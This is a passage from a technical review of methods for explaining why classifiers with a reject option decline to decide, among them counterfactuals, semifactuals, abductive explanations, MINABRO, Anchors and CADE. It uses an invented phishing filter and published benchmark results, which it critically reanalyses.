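The second part excludes changes that make the system more doubtful, because the filter would be expected to reject an even more ambiguous email. Users can set the weight of each part, which matters because some parts conflict. For example, large changes are easier to make by altering many features, but the explanation should mention only a few.

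The algorithm produces several semifactuals by blacklisting every feature it has already used and searching again. If it may change only one feature at a time, its first semifactual for the parcel notice would raise u from 0.4 to 1. The second could lower sender novelty from 0.6 to 0.21, which gives a score of −0.97, and the third could lower link mismatch from 0.5 to 0.21, which gives −0.96.

The third explanation is true but could easily mislead. The analyst would read that even a much smaller link mismatch would have made no difference, although the filter would have delivered the mail at a mismatch of 0.20. A method that rewards large changes will often choose an input just short of the point where the system would make a decision. Artelt and Hammer suggest pairing a semifactual with a counterfactual, which would solve this problem.

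They tested the method with the same classifiers and data as the surrogate, computing three semifactuals for each input. Between 40% and 100% were valid, meaning that the system still rejected the altered input and was at least as certain as before. The lowest rates, 40% and 49%, came from the naive Bayes classifier on the fibrosis and pregnancy data. Invalid results are possible because the loss penalizes breaking the rules but doesn't prevent it, whereas the prototype method enforces the threshold as a strict condition. An operator could discard invalid semifactuals by checking each one against the system before showing it.

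### The noise test

None of these measures shows whether an explanation identifies the real reason for a rejection. To test this, Artelt and colleagues created rejections with a known cause by adding noise to a randomly chosen 30% of the features in the test data. They then took the inputs that the system rejected only after they added the noise, and counted how many of the noisy features each explanation named.

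An explanation that names every feature gets a perfect result, so the figures are best read alongside the explanations' lengths. The ranges below cover the different data sets and, for the surrogate, the three classifiers. The lengths come from a separate test, so the comparison is rough.

| Explanation | Share of all features it uses | Share of disturbed features it names |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, relative similarity | 24–44% | 96–100% |
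| Prototypes, distance to boundary | 12–22% | 45–72% |
| Prototypes, class probability | 70–97% | 75–100% |
| Nearest training case that the system decided | 61–100% | 100% |
| Surrogate, important features | 4–43% | 18–58% |
| Surrogate, counterfactual | 2–11% | 4–50% |

An explanation that picked features at random would get about the same figure in both columns. Relative similarity does far better, and distance to the boundary also does well for such short explanations. The probability score does not do well. On the fibrosis data, its explanations included 96% of the features but only 75% of the disturbed ones.

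The surrogate's results vary more. On the breast cancer data with a nearest-neighbour classifier, it listed 17% of the features as important, and these included half of the disturbed ones. On the fibrosis data with the same classifier, it listed 43% of the features but included only 30% of the disturbed ones, which is worse than picking features at random. Artelt and colleagues say the surrogate missed features because short explanations leave some out and because the tree was not sensitive enough to the noise. The surrogate and prototype tests used different classifiers and certainty scores, so the table can't show which method is better.

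The test is also unfair to counterfactuals in one respect. The invented filter delivers a mail with m = 0.5, n = 0.3 and u = 0.1, which has a score of −1. If noise raises u to 0.7, the score becomes −0.4 and the filter rejects the mail. Lowering m by 0.15 is the smallest change that would produce a decision, because the link has four times the weight of the wording. This counterfactual is correct, but it doesn't include u, the feature that the noise changed. The test measures whether an explanation identifies the cause of the rejection, while a counterfactual gives the easiest way to undo it. An engineer looking for a broken sensor needs the cause, but an analyst who wants to know what would settle a mail may find the counterfactual more useful.

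Semifactuals should identify features that made no difference, so a low result is desirable. They identified 8% to 21% of the disturbed features, which Artelt and Hammer take as a sign that the method works. But each semifactual changed only about one feature. On the breast cancer data, three features picked at random from 30 would include 10% of the disturbed ones on average, and the method's 8% to 9% is close to that.

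The tests also used few cases. Artelt and colleagues split each data set into five parts and tested on one part at a time. Each part of the fibrosis data had about 24 patients, and only those whose result changed from a decision to a rejection needed an explanation.

In *I do not know! but why?*, Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2023) later combined conformal prediction and local surrogates in one framework. It offers counterfactuals, semifactuals and factual explanations. Factual explanations typically point to similar cases with the same outcome. The abstract reports benchmarks on six data sets and mentions no test with people.

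### Distance as the certainty score

All the methods so far explain an existing reject option. *L2loRe*, by Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, builds the explanation into the reject option itself. For each input, the system uses an existing method to generate a set of counterfactuals, in the form of rules, that would change the classifier's label. The distance to the nearest counterfactual is the certainty score. If a very small change would reverse the label, the system rejects the input and gives that counterfactual as the reason.

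The classifier in the invented filter leans towards phishing for the parcel notice, but would lean the other way if m fell by just over 0.05. With a threshold of 0.25, L2loRe would reject the mail, and its explanation could be that a tiny difference in the link would have reversed the verdict. A change of 0.25 in m moves the score by 1, so this rule rejects the same mails as the original filter where m can change enough. The explanation can't contradict the rejection, because both come from the same number.

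The design covers only ambiguity, as Punzi and colleagues acknowledge, so an unfamiliar email far from the boundary still gets a decision. If the search misses the nearest counterfactual, the system will overestimate its certainty and may decide a doubtful case. The measure of distance also matters. On a set of German credit applications, one chosen threshold was 3,717, compared with 0.5 on data about students. Large numbers such as loan amounts may have dominated the distance, although Punzi and colleagues do not say so.

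Punzi and colleagues tested L2loRe on 200 cases from each of six data sets. They capped rejections at 60% and chose the threshold in several ways, one of which aimed for the highest accuracy on decided cases:

| Data | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy on decided cases | Cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 72.0% | 82.7% | 59.5% |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 65.0% | 85.4% | 59.0% |
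| Students | 77.5% | 89.0% | 45.5% |
| German credit | 73.5% | 80.3% | 34.0% |
| Wine quality | 71.5% | 71.7% | 1.0% |
| Adult (income) | 87.5% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

The COMPAS result looks much weaker when counted in cases. Without rejection, the classifier got 144 of the 200 right. L2loRe rejected 119 and got 67 of the remaining 81 right, so the rejected cases included 42 wrong answers and 77 right ones. Rejecting 119 cases at random would have caught about 33 wrong answers, so the certainty score did better than chance, but not by much. A perfect ranking would have caught all 56 wrong answers. With only 81 decided cases, the 82.7% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

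Punzi and colleagues also chose thresholds with a measure that counts the rejection of a right answer as a mistake. On that measure, the best threshold for COMPAS rejected only 1.5% of cases. They describe all these findings as preliminary. For mail, the approach would be worth using only if analysts had time to review many rejections, or if the distance ranked mails much better than it did the COMPAS cases.

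Explanations can also help decide which inputs to reject. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) proposes that a system should reject an input when it can't give a good explanation of its prediction, even if the prediction is reliable.

### Choosing among many valid explanations

The parcel notice has infinitely many correct counterfactuals besides the two at the start. For example, the filter would also have blocked it if sender novelty had been 0.87, or if m had been 0.6 and n 0.74.

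*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods can produce clearly different counterfactuals, and that researchers have no agreed measure of quality beyond checking that a counterfactual is valid. It describes narrowing the choice by dropping any explanation that another one beats on at least one criterion and matches or beats on all the others. The remaining explanations are called a Pareto front.

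If the only criteria are the size of the change and the number of features changed, raising m by 0.2 is better than raising n by 0.27, so the method discards the second explanation. But an analyst may find it easier to investigate a sender than a link. If ease of checking is a third criterion, the method keeps both explanations. It therefore still depends on someone choosing the right criteria.

Those criteria may not reflect what people want. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which common quality measures often did not match people's preferences. Participants also disagreed with the fixed weights the measures gave to features. The study examined counterfactuals in general, not rejections, but it is a reason for caution about the short, close counterfactuals that most of these methods aim for.

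Another option is to show several counterfactuals, since some are more useful than others. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) gives the example of advice to change one's age, which is much less useful than advice to change something within one's control. The counterfactuals should also differ enough to be worth reading. *DCFO* (2025), which explains why a method marked a data point as an outlier, divides the space of possible inputs into regions and accepts at most one counterfactual from each. For an undecided email, two natural regions are the inputs the filter would block and those it would deliver.

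*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that people who want to contest a decision should be able to request several counterfactuals themselves, because no procedure can find one that suits everybody. They would still need some idea of what evidence to look for, and the paper warns of a trade-off with privacy. With a mail filter, repeated requests would also help an attacker find its cut-offs.

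People can also read too much into a single counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old loan applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000 instead of $4,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. Both assumptions can be false if the model is complicated.

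The first assumption is especially risky with a reject option that covers novelty, because taking the recommended change too far can lead to another rejection. In the earlier example with two prototypes on a scale, a mail at 0.4 would get a decision if it moved down to 0.37. It would keep getting one down to −1.37, but below that the system would reject it again for being too unusual.

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides the explanation should state its limits on a card. For the parcel notice, the provider could write that the filter would block the mail at any link mismatch of 0.7 or more, as long as the sender was no more familiar and the wording no less urgent. This holds for the invented filter because each feature pushes the score in only one direction. A provider with a complicated model would have to compute the limits, and might find them too narrow for the explanation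 to be useful.

A counterfactual that only just reaches the threshold is fragile in another way, because the system would be barely certain enough to decide the input it describes. *CONFEX* (2025) uses conformal prediction to keep counterfactuals for ordinary classifications out of uncertain regions. A designer could do something similar for rejections by requiring the certainty score to exceed the threshold by some margin. This would make the explanation more robust, but it would require a larger change to the input.

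### From tables of measurements to mail and road images

The wine and medical data have a few dozen features at most, each with a clear meaning, such as blood glucose. A filter that uses a small set of designed features, like the invented one, has similar data. For such a filter, the tests are reasonable evidence that software can produce short explanations, but they also suggest that many of these explanations will miss the cause of the rejection. The pregnancy records are the closest match to a company's mail in one respect, because only 0.8% of them are abnormal and phishing is similarly rare. On those records, the surrogate's important features included 45% to 58% of the disturbed ones.

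The tests provide much less information about a filter that reads the full text with a language model. Rewording one sentence changes many of the model's internal numbers at once, so there may be no single feature that explains the rejection. Random noise is also a poor substitute for a phisher's edits, which are deliberate and meant to keep the email convincing.

A photograph has many thousands of pixels, and a search for the smallest change that makes the model certain may find a faint pattern that means nothing to a person. Such a pattern would not help an engineer explain why an automated car could not identify a shape at the kerb.

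Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, addressed this problem before the work on explaining rejections began. Their method explains why a Bayesian neural network, which estimates its own uncertainty, is unsure about an input. A second model learns to compress inputs into short codes and turn codes back into realistic inputs. The method then changes the code instead of the pixels, searching for an input that is close to the original but leaves the network less uncertain. For a badly written digit, it can produce a similar digit with the lower part corrected. The method has no threshold, so a designer who used it to explain rejections would have to check that the system would reach a decision on the new input.

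Antorán and colleagues also devised a stricter test than adding noise. They trained a generative model on real data and used it to create artificial inputs whose true ambiguity they knew. They could then check whether an explanation reduced that ambiguity or only exploited a weakness in the network. In a separate user study, the explanations helped people predict which new inputs the network would be uncertain about. This is evidence that the explanations are useful to people, which the tests of the four methods above do not provide, but it concerns uncertainty in general, not rejected cases.

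Unfamiliar images remain difficult to explain this way. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) examined counterfactuals for handwritten digits. For the image least like the training data, the counterfactual offered no meaningful insight, and the paper concludes that the system should withhold such an explanation. The carnival float in the earlier driving example would probably pose the same problem. The nearest input the car could classify might be a picture of a lorry, and an engineer would learn little from hearing that the car would have recognised the float if it had been a lorry.

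## Computer tests: explanations proved sufficient

The methods so far explain a rejection by changing the input. Another approach looks for the features that were enough to cause the rejection. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the outcome whatever the other features are, and removing any value from the set would break the guarantee. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) proposed computing such sets for ordinary classifications.

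For the parcel notice, the link mismatch (m = 0.5) and the sender novelty (n = 0.6) form an abductive explanation. With both fixed, the score stays between −0.2 and 0.8 whatever the wording, so the filter always declines to decide. This explanation covers every change of wording, whereas a semifactual covers only one. Proving it requires the filter's formula, so a local surrogate can't provide the proof.

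### Two limits instead of one

An explanation guarantees a rejection only if it keeps the score above the delivery cut-off (−1) and below the blocking cut-off (1). The table gives the range of possible scores when some of the parcel notice's values stay fixed and the others vary freely.

| Fixed values | Lowest score | Highest score | Rejection guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| m and n | −0.2 | 0.8 | yes |
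| m and u | −1.6 | 1.4 | no |
| n and u | −1.8 | 2.2 | no |
| m | −2.0 | 2.0 | no |
| n | −2.2 | 2.8 | no |
| u | −3.6 | 3.4 | no |

Link mismatch and sender novelty are therefore the only abductive explanation of this rejection.

An explanation of a classification only has to keep the score on the right side of one limit. For example, a mail with m = 0.9, n = 0.8 and u = 0.9 scores 2.9, so the filter blocks it. An explanation of the block must fix enough of these values to keep the score at 1 or more, with no upper limit. Fixing m and n is enough, because the score then cannot fall below 2.

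### Removing features one at a time

*Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to compute these explanations. The method, first presented at a conference in 2023, applies to linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features, as the invented filter does.

An explanation depends on the input's values as well as on the weights, so an engineer can't read it off the weights alone. Rocha Filho and colleagues give an example with two features that range from 0 to 1 and the score −0.8f₁ + 2f₂ + 0.05, where a positive score means the positive class. Although f₂ has the larger weight, if f₁ is about 0.05, the score is positive for any value of f₂, so f₁ alone explains the classification.

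Their algorithm starts with all the features fixed and goes through them one by one:

1. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
2. Ask whether the score could now go above the upper threshold.
3. Ask whether it could now go below the lower threshold.
4. If both answers are no, leave the feature out of the explanation. Otherwise fix it again.

The second and third steps are linear programs, which standard software solves efficiently, so the total time grows only polynomially with the number of features. For the parcel notice, the algorithm must keep m and n but can drop u.

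The result never contains an unnecessary feature, but it may not be the smallest explanation, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm checks the features. Suppose an email has a score of 0, and three features could move the score by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in either direction. If the algorithm starts by freeing the first feature, the score could reach 0.9, which leaves too little room to free either of the others, so the explanation contains those two. If it starts with the other two, it can free both, and the explanation contains only the first.

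### Finding the smallest set

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* introduces MINABRO, a method that finds a smallest explanation by considering all the features together. It starts with no features fixed and calculates how much fixing each one would narrow the range of possible scores. For the invented filter, that range is initially −4 to 4. For the parcel notice, the highest possible score must fall by more than 3 and the lowest must rise by more than 3.

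| Feature | Lowers the highest score by | Raises the lowest score by |
|---|---|---|
| Link mismatch, m = 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sender novelty, n = 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Urgent wording, u = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

MINABRO then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each feature j has a variable zⱼ, which is 1 if the feature is in the explanation and 0 if it is not. Let H and L be the highest and lowest scores with nothing fixed, and let hⱼ and lⱼ be the feature's entries in the two columns. The program, in slightly simplified notation, is:

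minimise z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

subject to H − (h₁z₁ + … + hₙzₙ) ≤ upper threshold

and L + (l₁z₁ + … + lₙzₙ) ≥ lower threshold

(The invented filter decides a mail whose score is exactly on a cut-off, so it would need strict inequalities.) Without u, only m and n together satisfy both conditions, since they lower the top by 3.2 and raise the bottom by 3.8.

The program is correct because the score is a sum and each feature varies independently. The highest possible score is the sum of each free feature's largest contribution and each fixed feature's actual contribution, and some possible input reaches it. The same holds for the lowest score, with each free feature's smallest contribution. So a set of features meets both conditions exactly when it guarantees the rejection, and the program picks the smallest such set. This set has no unnecessary features, because removing one would leave a smaller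 set that still guarantees the rejection.

Explaining a classification is easier. For the blocked mail above, the lowest score has to rise from −4 to 1, a gain of 5. Fixing m adds 3.6, n adds 2.4 and u adds 0.9. MINABRO sorts the features by gain and takes them from the top until the total is enough, so here it takes m and n. No single feature adds more than 3.6, so no smaller set would be enough. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea for linear classifiers without a reject option. MINABRO only has to replace the boundary between the classes with the relevant threshold.

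Sorting doesn't work for rejections because there are two columns, which can rank the features differently. A feature near the top of its range raises the lowest score a lot but barely lowers the highest. The integer program is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, but the cases in the tests were easy.

### The Spambase test

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* tested MINABRO on ten public data sets, with logistic regression as the linear classifier. The data set closest to phishing detection is Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails from 1999. The *Spambase* page from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) lists 57 features, which measure how often 48 words and six punctuation marks or symbols appear and how long the runs of capital letters are. No feature describes a link or a sender, and the unwanted mail is ordinary spam such as advertisements and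 chain letters.

The test used 1,381 of the emails. The classifier was right on 62.27% of them when it had to decide every one. With the reject option, it rejected 68.21% and was right on 94.99% of the rest.

| Method | Features per rejection | Features per classification | Time per rejection | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINABRO | 44.03 | 28.20 | 5.5 ms | Sufficient and smallest |
| Linear programming | 48.89 | 30.19 | 3,785 ms | Sufficient, none to spare |
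| Anchors (sampling) | 2.17 | 1.24 | 14,508 ms | No certainty for every input |

The filter rejected 942 emails and decided 439, of which it got 417 right. Without the reject option, it would have been wrong on 521 emails, so about 499 of those errors would have been on the rejected ones. It would have been right on slightly less than half of the rejected emails, so rejecting them was clearly sensible.

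A better classifier would have needed to reject far fewer messages. UCI gives a typical error rate of about 7% for this collection, compared with nearly 38% here. The 68% rejection rate is therefore not typical of mail filters. The figure of 44 features may not be typical either, because a better classifier would have different weights and thresholds.

Speed matters if a filter has to explain every rejection. At the average times, explaining all 942 would take MINABRO about five seconds, the linear-programming method about an hour and Anchors nearly four hours. But much of the gap between the first two probably comes from how the linear-programming method was implemented. It calls a solver again for each feature, although for a linear score its two checks need only addition, as MINABRO's formulas show. A version that did the addition directly should take far less than 3.8 seconds per explanation.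 MINABRO's shorter explanations are a more secure advantage, and on Spambase they save about five features out of 49.

One result is hard to reconcile with MINABRO's guarantee of minimum size. On the Heart Disease data, explanations of rejections had 6.84 features on average with MINABRO and 6.61 with the linear-programming method. This is impossible if both methods explained the same cases with the same thresholds, because no sufficient set can be smaller than the minimum. The difference comes to about nine features in total across the 38 rejected cases. The paper doesn't discuss it. The proof still holds, so the likelier causes are a fault in the code, a solver's rounding tolerance or an error in the reported figures. Anyone with the data could find out by computing the highest and lowest scores for each explanation. On the other nine data sets, MINABRO's average for rejections was the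 same or smaller.

### Why the explanations are long

Explanations of rejections were longer than explanations of classifications on seven of the ten data sets. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* suggests that this is because explanations of rejections have to respect two limits.

The width of the undecided band also affects how long explanations are. If a single feature can move the score by more than the width of the band, every explanation of a rejection must include it. In the invented filter the band is 2 wide, while m can move the score by 4 and n by 3, so both would appear in the explanation of every rejected mail. This probably also explains why each explanation needed all eight features in the Pima diabetes data, where the band was only 0.08 wide and only three cases were rejected. For any one rejected input, a wider band can shorten the smallest explanation but never lengthen it.

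The length of an explanation also depends on the classifier's weights. In the MINABRO test on breast cancer data with 30 features, explanations of rejections had exactly two features, with a band 0.98 wide. Rocha Filho and colleagues had used the same data with a different linear classifier and a band 0.73 wide, and their explanations averaged 27 features. A developer who needs short explanations could therefore compare several models before choosing one.

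The explanations are also long partly because they must hold for inputs that cannot exist. The tests scaled every feature to a range from 0 to 1 and let each vary independently. For Spambase, this allows an email in which dozens of words all reach their highest frequency at once. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, show how to add background knowledge to this kind of reasoning, such as the rule that an unemployed person can't have a salary above $50,000. Ruling out impossible inputs may shorten the smallest explanation and never lengthens it, but the features would no longer vary independently, so the simple sums behind MINABRO would need replacing. The ranges can also be too narrow. The guarantee doesn't cover a new email that uses a word more often than any email in the collection did.

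### Anchors and short explanations

Anchors is a popular method that tests possible rules on sampled inputs instead of reasoning about all inputs. The precision of a rule is the share of inputs matching it that get the same outcome. According to *MAnchors* (2025), Anchors looks for a rule that very probably reaches a chosen precision, and prefers the one that covers the most inputs. The MINABRO test required 95% precision and treated "rejected" as a third class, because Anchors cannot handle rejection separately.

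A rule can pass this test and still mislead. Suppose sender novelty is between 0.34 and 0.66 in nearly all the sampled mail. The filter would then reject nearly every mail with a link mismatch of 0.5, so the mismatch alone could serve as the explanation. But if such a mail came from a completely unfamiliar sender (n = 1), the score would be at least 1 and the filter would block it. Phishers can easily write from a new address, so the exceptions may include the mails that matter most.

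*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used logic to check whether Anchors' explanations of ordinary classifications held for every possible input. More than 99% failed on two data sets, and more than 80% failed on two others. These figures make Anchors look worse than it is, because a rule that holds for 95% of inputs counts as a failure even though it meets Anchors' own standard. Siala and colleagues found that Anchors' rules for different inputs can also contradict each other, in that two rules may apply to the same input but predict different classes.

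The high rejection rate probably helped Anchors give short explanations on Spambase. If a filter rejects 68% of all mail, a rule with no conditions is right about two-thirds of the time, and one or two conditions may be enough to reach 95%. Results on the Sonar data, which have 60 features, are consistent with this. In the MINABRO test, the classifier rejected 71% of the Sonar cases, and Anchors used about two features to explain a rejection. In the earlier test by Rocha Filho and colleagues, the classifier rejected 20%, and Anchors used about 58 features, slightly more than the 56 used by the method with a guarantee.

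On images of handwritten digits, the rules Anchors produced to explain rejections contained no features. An empty rule implies that the classifier rejects almost every image, but it rejected only 7% of the test images.

### Can an analyst use 44 features?

People almost certainly could not use long explanations of this kind by reading them. The evidence on length comes from other kinds of explanation, but it all favours short ones. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that almost every increase in complexity made people slower, and that extra lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated terms did. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a user study on scheduling in which 64% of participants found an explanation with two items easier to understand than one with three, and 81% found two items easier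 than four. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that found people were most accurate with at most eight concepts and recommended a strict maximum of 32.

An analyst would also have trouble acting on the list. For Spambase, it would consist mainly of word frequencies, such as how often "telnet" or "meeting" appeared, and many of those would be zero. The list guarantees that the filter would reject any mail with those 44 values, but it doesn't show which of them to investigate.

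The features left out of the explanation, 13 on average, may be more useful. The proof shows that no change to them, alone or together, would have led to a decision, so an analyst could safely ignore them. Any counterfactual has to change at least one feature in the explanation, which could help a developer narrow the search for counterfactuals. An explanation with 44 of 57 features narrows the search only a little, but one with two of 30 would narrow it a lot.

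Another option is to accept slightly less than certainty, which can make explanations much shorter. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an extreme example. A classifier has 1,000 yes-or-no features. A yes on the first adds 1,000 to the total, a yes on any other adds 1, and a no adds nothing. The result is positive if the total reaches 1,250. For an input with a yes on every feature, a guaranteed explanation needs the first feature and 250 others. But if the other 999 answers are random, the first feature alone gives a positive result more than 99.9999% of the time.

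Subercaseaux and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can find such explanations efficiently for linear models if it may adjust the required probability slightly. Their result covers only yes-or-no features, though, and assumes that both answers are equally likely, which is a problem for a mail filter because phishers don't choose their words at random. It also relies on sorting the features by how much they support the classification, and this method would not carry over directly to a rejection with two limits. A short explanation that usually holds is probably better for an analyst who wants a quick pointer, as long as its failure rate is given. A guarantee is more useful to an auditor or a developer, who can use software to check thousands of long explanations.

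### Beyond linear models with two classes

Both methods with a guarantee apply only to linear models that choose between two classes. They also reject an input only when its score is near the boundary, so the explanations cover ambiguous inputs but not unfamiliar ones. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* proposes extending MINABRO to more classes and to explanations that give ranges instead of exact values.

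The parcel notice's explanation would be more informative if it gave ranges. The filter would also have rejected any mail with a link mismatch from 0.40 to 0.52 and a sender novelty from 0.50 to 0.63, whatever the wording. But a wider range for one feature leaves less room for the other. If the mismatch could be anything between 0.30 and 0.55, the novelty would have to stay at exactly 0.6. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) addresses this for ordinary classifications by limiting how far the first ranges can expand. The resulting explanations covered up to 72.6% more cases than those produced by widening each range as far as possible in turn, but took about 56% more computing time. The tests included small neural networks as well as linear models.

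In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) explain the predictions of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their explanations guarantee a minimum level of confidence as well as the class. They translate every path through the trees into a logical rule and use a solver to search for an input that matches the explanation but breaks the guarantee. The explanations are only modestly longer than ordinary abductive explanations. In a system with a reject option, setting the minimum at the rejection threshold would guarantee that the system decides. Explaining a rejection would require a guarantee that confidence stays below the threshold, which Chagas and colleagues did not test.

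For more complex models, *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* suggests fitting a linear surrogate with its own reject option near one input and applying MINABRO to the surrogate. This could work with a filter that uses the full text of an email, but the proof would apply only to the surrogate. If the surrogate approximated the filter poorly, an explanation proved sufficient for the surrogate could be wrong for the filter.

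## Computer tests: unfamiliar inputs and the sources of uncertainty

The methods so far mostly explain why an input is too close to the boundary between two classes. For a novel input, such as the calendar invitation with a phone number, an explanation has to describe how it differs from the mail the filter was trained on.

### Learning what counts as unfamiliar

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that flags unfamiliar inputs in security data and names the features that make them unfamiliar. It runs beside an existing classifier, which needs no changes. The hard part is measuring how far an input is from familiar ones, because the Android apps in the tests have 1,340 features, and two apps can differ in many of them and still be the same kind of malware.

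CADE therefore learns a distance from labelled examples. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. For the Android apps, the code is seven numbers long. Training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × pair penalty

where λ sets the weight of the second part. For two training samples whose codes are a distance d apart, the pair penalty is d² if they belong to the same class. If they belong to different classes, it is (m − d)² when d is below a margin m, and zero otherwise. Training therefore pulls each class into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters apart.

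CADE then finds the centre of each cluster, the median distance of its members from the centre, and how much those distances usually vary. It scores a new input against each class:

score = |distance to centre − median distance| / usual variation

If even the lowest score is above 3.5, CADE flags the input as unfamiliar. Suppose fake parcel notices have a median distance of 1.0 and a variation of 0.2. A mail at a distance of 2.0 gets a score of 5, so it does not fit the class. In a looser class with a variation of 0.5, the same distance would give a score of 2, and the mail would fit. The published formula also gives a score of 5 to a mail exactly at the centre of the parcel class, so CADE could flag a very typical mail as unfamiliar. Counting only distances above the median would avoid this.

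To explain a flag, CADE takes the training sample nearest to the centre of the closest class. The explanation is a small set of features that, when copied from that sample into the unfamiliar input, bring the input's code close to the centre. The altered input does not have to come close enough for CADE to accept it. Yang and colleagues chose this design because unfamiliar inputs can be so far from every class that small changes rarely get them accepted, which leaves an ordinary counterfactual search with nothing to guide it.

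CADE's explanation depends on which class is closest to the invitation. If that class is genuine meeting invitations, the explanation might be the phone number and the unpaid bill. If it is phishing mails about bills, the explanation might be the missing link.

### How well CADE worked

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families and on 130,702 network connections, which were either harmless or from three kinds of attack. They left one malware family or attack out of the training data, then checked whether CADE flagged it as new. The F1 score below combines the share of flagged samples that were new with the share of new samples that the system flagged. Transcend is an earlier system that uses credibility as its certainty score.

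| System | F1, Android malware | F1, network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Transcend | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Autoencoder without the pair penalty | 0.72 | 0.74 |

They tested the explanations on one new malware family, FakeDoc, and one new attack, Infiltration.

| Measure | FakeDoc | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest centre | 5.36 | 11.72 |
| Distance after changing the features CADE named | 0.07 | 2.35 |
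| Distance after changing as many random features | 5.42 | 11.55 |
| Features named, on average | 44.7 of 1,340 | 16.2 of 83 |
| Altered inputs that CADE would accept | 97.64% | 1.41% |

The last row matters most for explaining a rejection. For FakeDoc, nearly every explanation is also a counterfactual, because changing the named features would have removed the flag. For Infiltration, the changes closed 80% of the distance, but CADE would still have flagged almost every altered connection. Those explanations are more like semifactuals, and an analyst could use them to identify differences but not to work out which changes would have removed the flag. The distance figures also favour CADE, because its search minimises distance.

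Yang and colleagues checked one FakeDoc explanation by hand. Of the 42 features it listed, the app had 27 and lacked 15. Many of the features involved reading and sending text messages, which fits published reports that FakeDoc signs victims up for premium text services. The list also included Wi-Fi and Bluetooth permissions, whose relevance is less obvious.

A test with the security company Blue Hexagon used 20,613 malicious Windows files from 395 families. With ten families in training, CADE detected 153 of 160 new families and had an F1 score of 0.95. With 15 training families, the score fell to 0.87. Some new variants of known families looked stranger than malware from new families, so an unfamiliar file isn't always a new kind of attack. Such variants may still be worth an analyst's time. In another test, a classifier's F1 score on newer Android apps rose from 0.70 to 0.92 after retraining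 with correct labels for 150 apps selected by CADE. Retraining with apps selected by Transcend never raised it above 0.76.

### Explaining unfamiliar malware by its behaviour

CADE measures unfamiliarity without using the classifier, so it can miss inputs that the classifier handles badly. In *DREAM*, He, Lei and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this and make the explanations easier to read. Like CADE, their system compresses an input and rebuilds it, but it then checks whether the classifier gives the rebuilt version the same answer as the original. Part of the compressed version represents ten named behaviours, such as remote control and stealthy downloading, so an explanation can list behaviours instead of dozens of permissions.

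DREAM was better than CADE at ranking new malware families above known ones, by about 16% on one data set and 8% on another. The gain came mainly with complicated classifiers, and the two systems did about equally well with the simplest one.

He and colleagues also compared explanations from two systems, DREAM and CADE, that name individual features. Changing the features that either system named closed about 97% of the distance to a familiar sample. They then measured the share of training samples that were at least as doubtful as the altered input, where a higher share means less doubt about the input. The share was 33% for DREAM's explanations and 17% for CADE's, so an input can come to look familiar and still leave the classifier unsure. However, the comparison is biased towards DREAM because they measured doubt with DREAM's own score.

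The behaviour labels came from threat reports about whole families, not from examining each app. The labels also limit what DREAM can describe, since a new family may do something that no label covers. A mail filter with labels such as "asks for payment" and "imitates a courier" would have the same problem with a new kind of fraud.

Similar work has continued on Windows malware. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, describe a method by Guldemir and colleagues that attributes a file's unfamiliarity to individual features. In a separate analysis, Guldemir and colleagues compared the capabilities of the groups of files their detector had separated, and the groups differed more clearly in some malware families than in others. Alharbi and Syed plan a system that gives an investigator a danger score, the features behind it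 and a warning when the file looks unfamiliar. They have published the test plan but no results. The features explain the danger score and play no part in the warning, so the investigator would still not learn why the file looked unfamiliar.

### Crediting features with the doubt

Uncertainty attribution divides a model's uncertainty among the input features, whereas ordinary feature attribution divides its prediction, so the two can give different results. CLUE, one of the first uncertainty attribution methods, by Antorán and colleagues, alters an input until the network is less uncertain. The differences between the original and altered inputs show which features contributed to the uncertainty.

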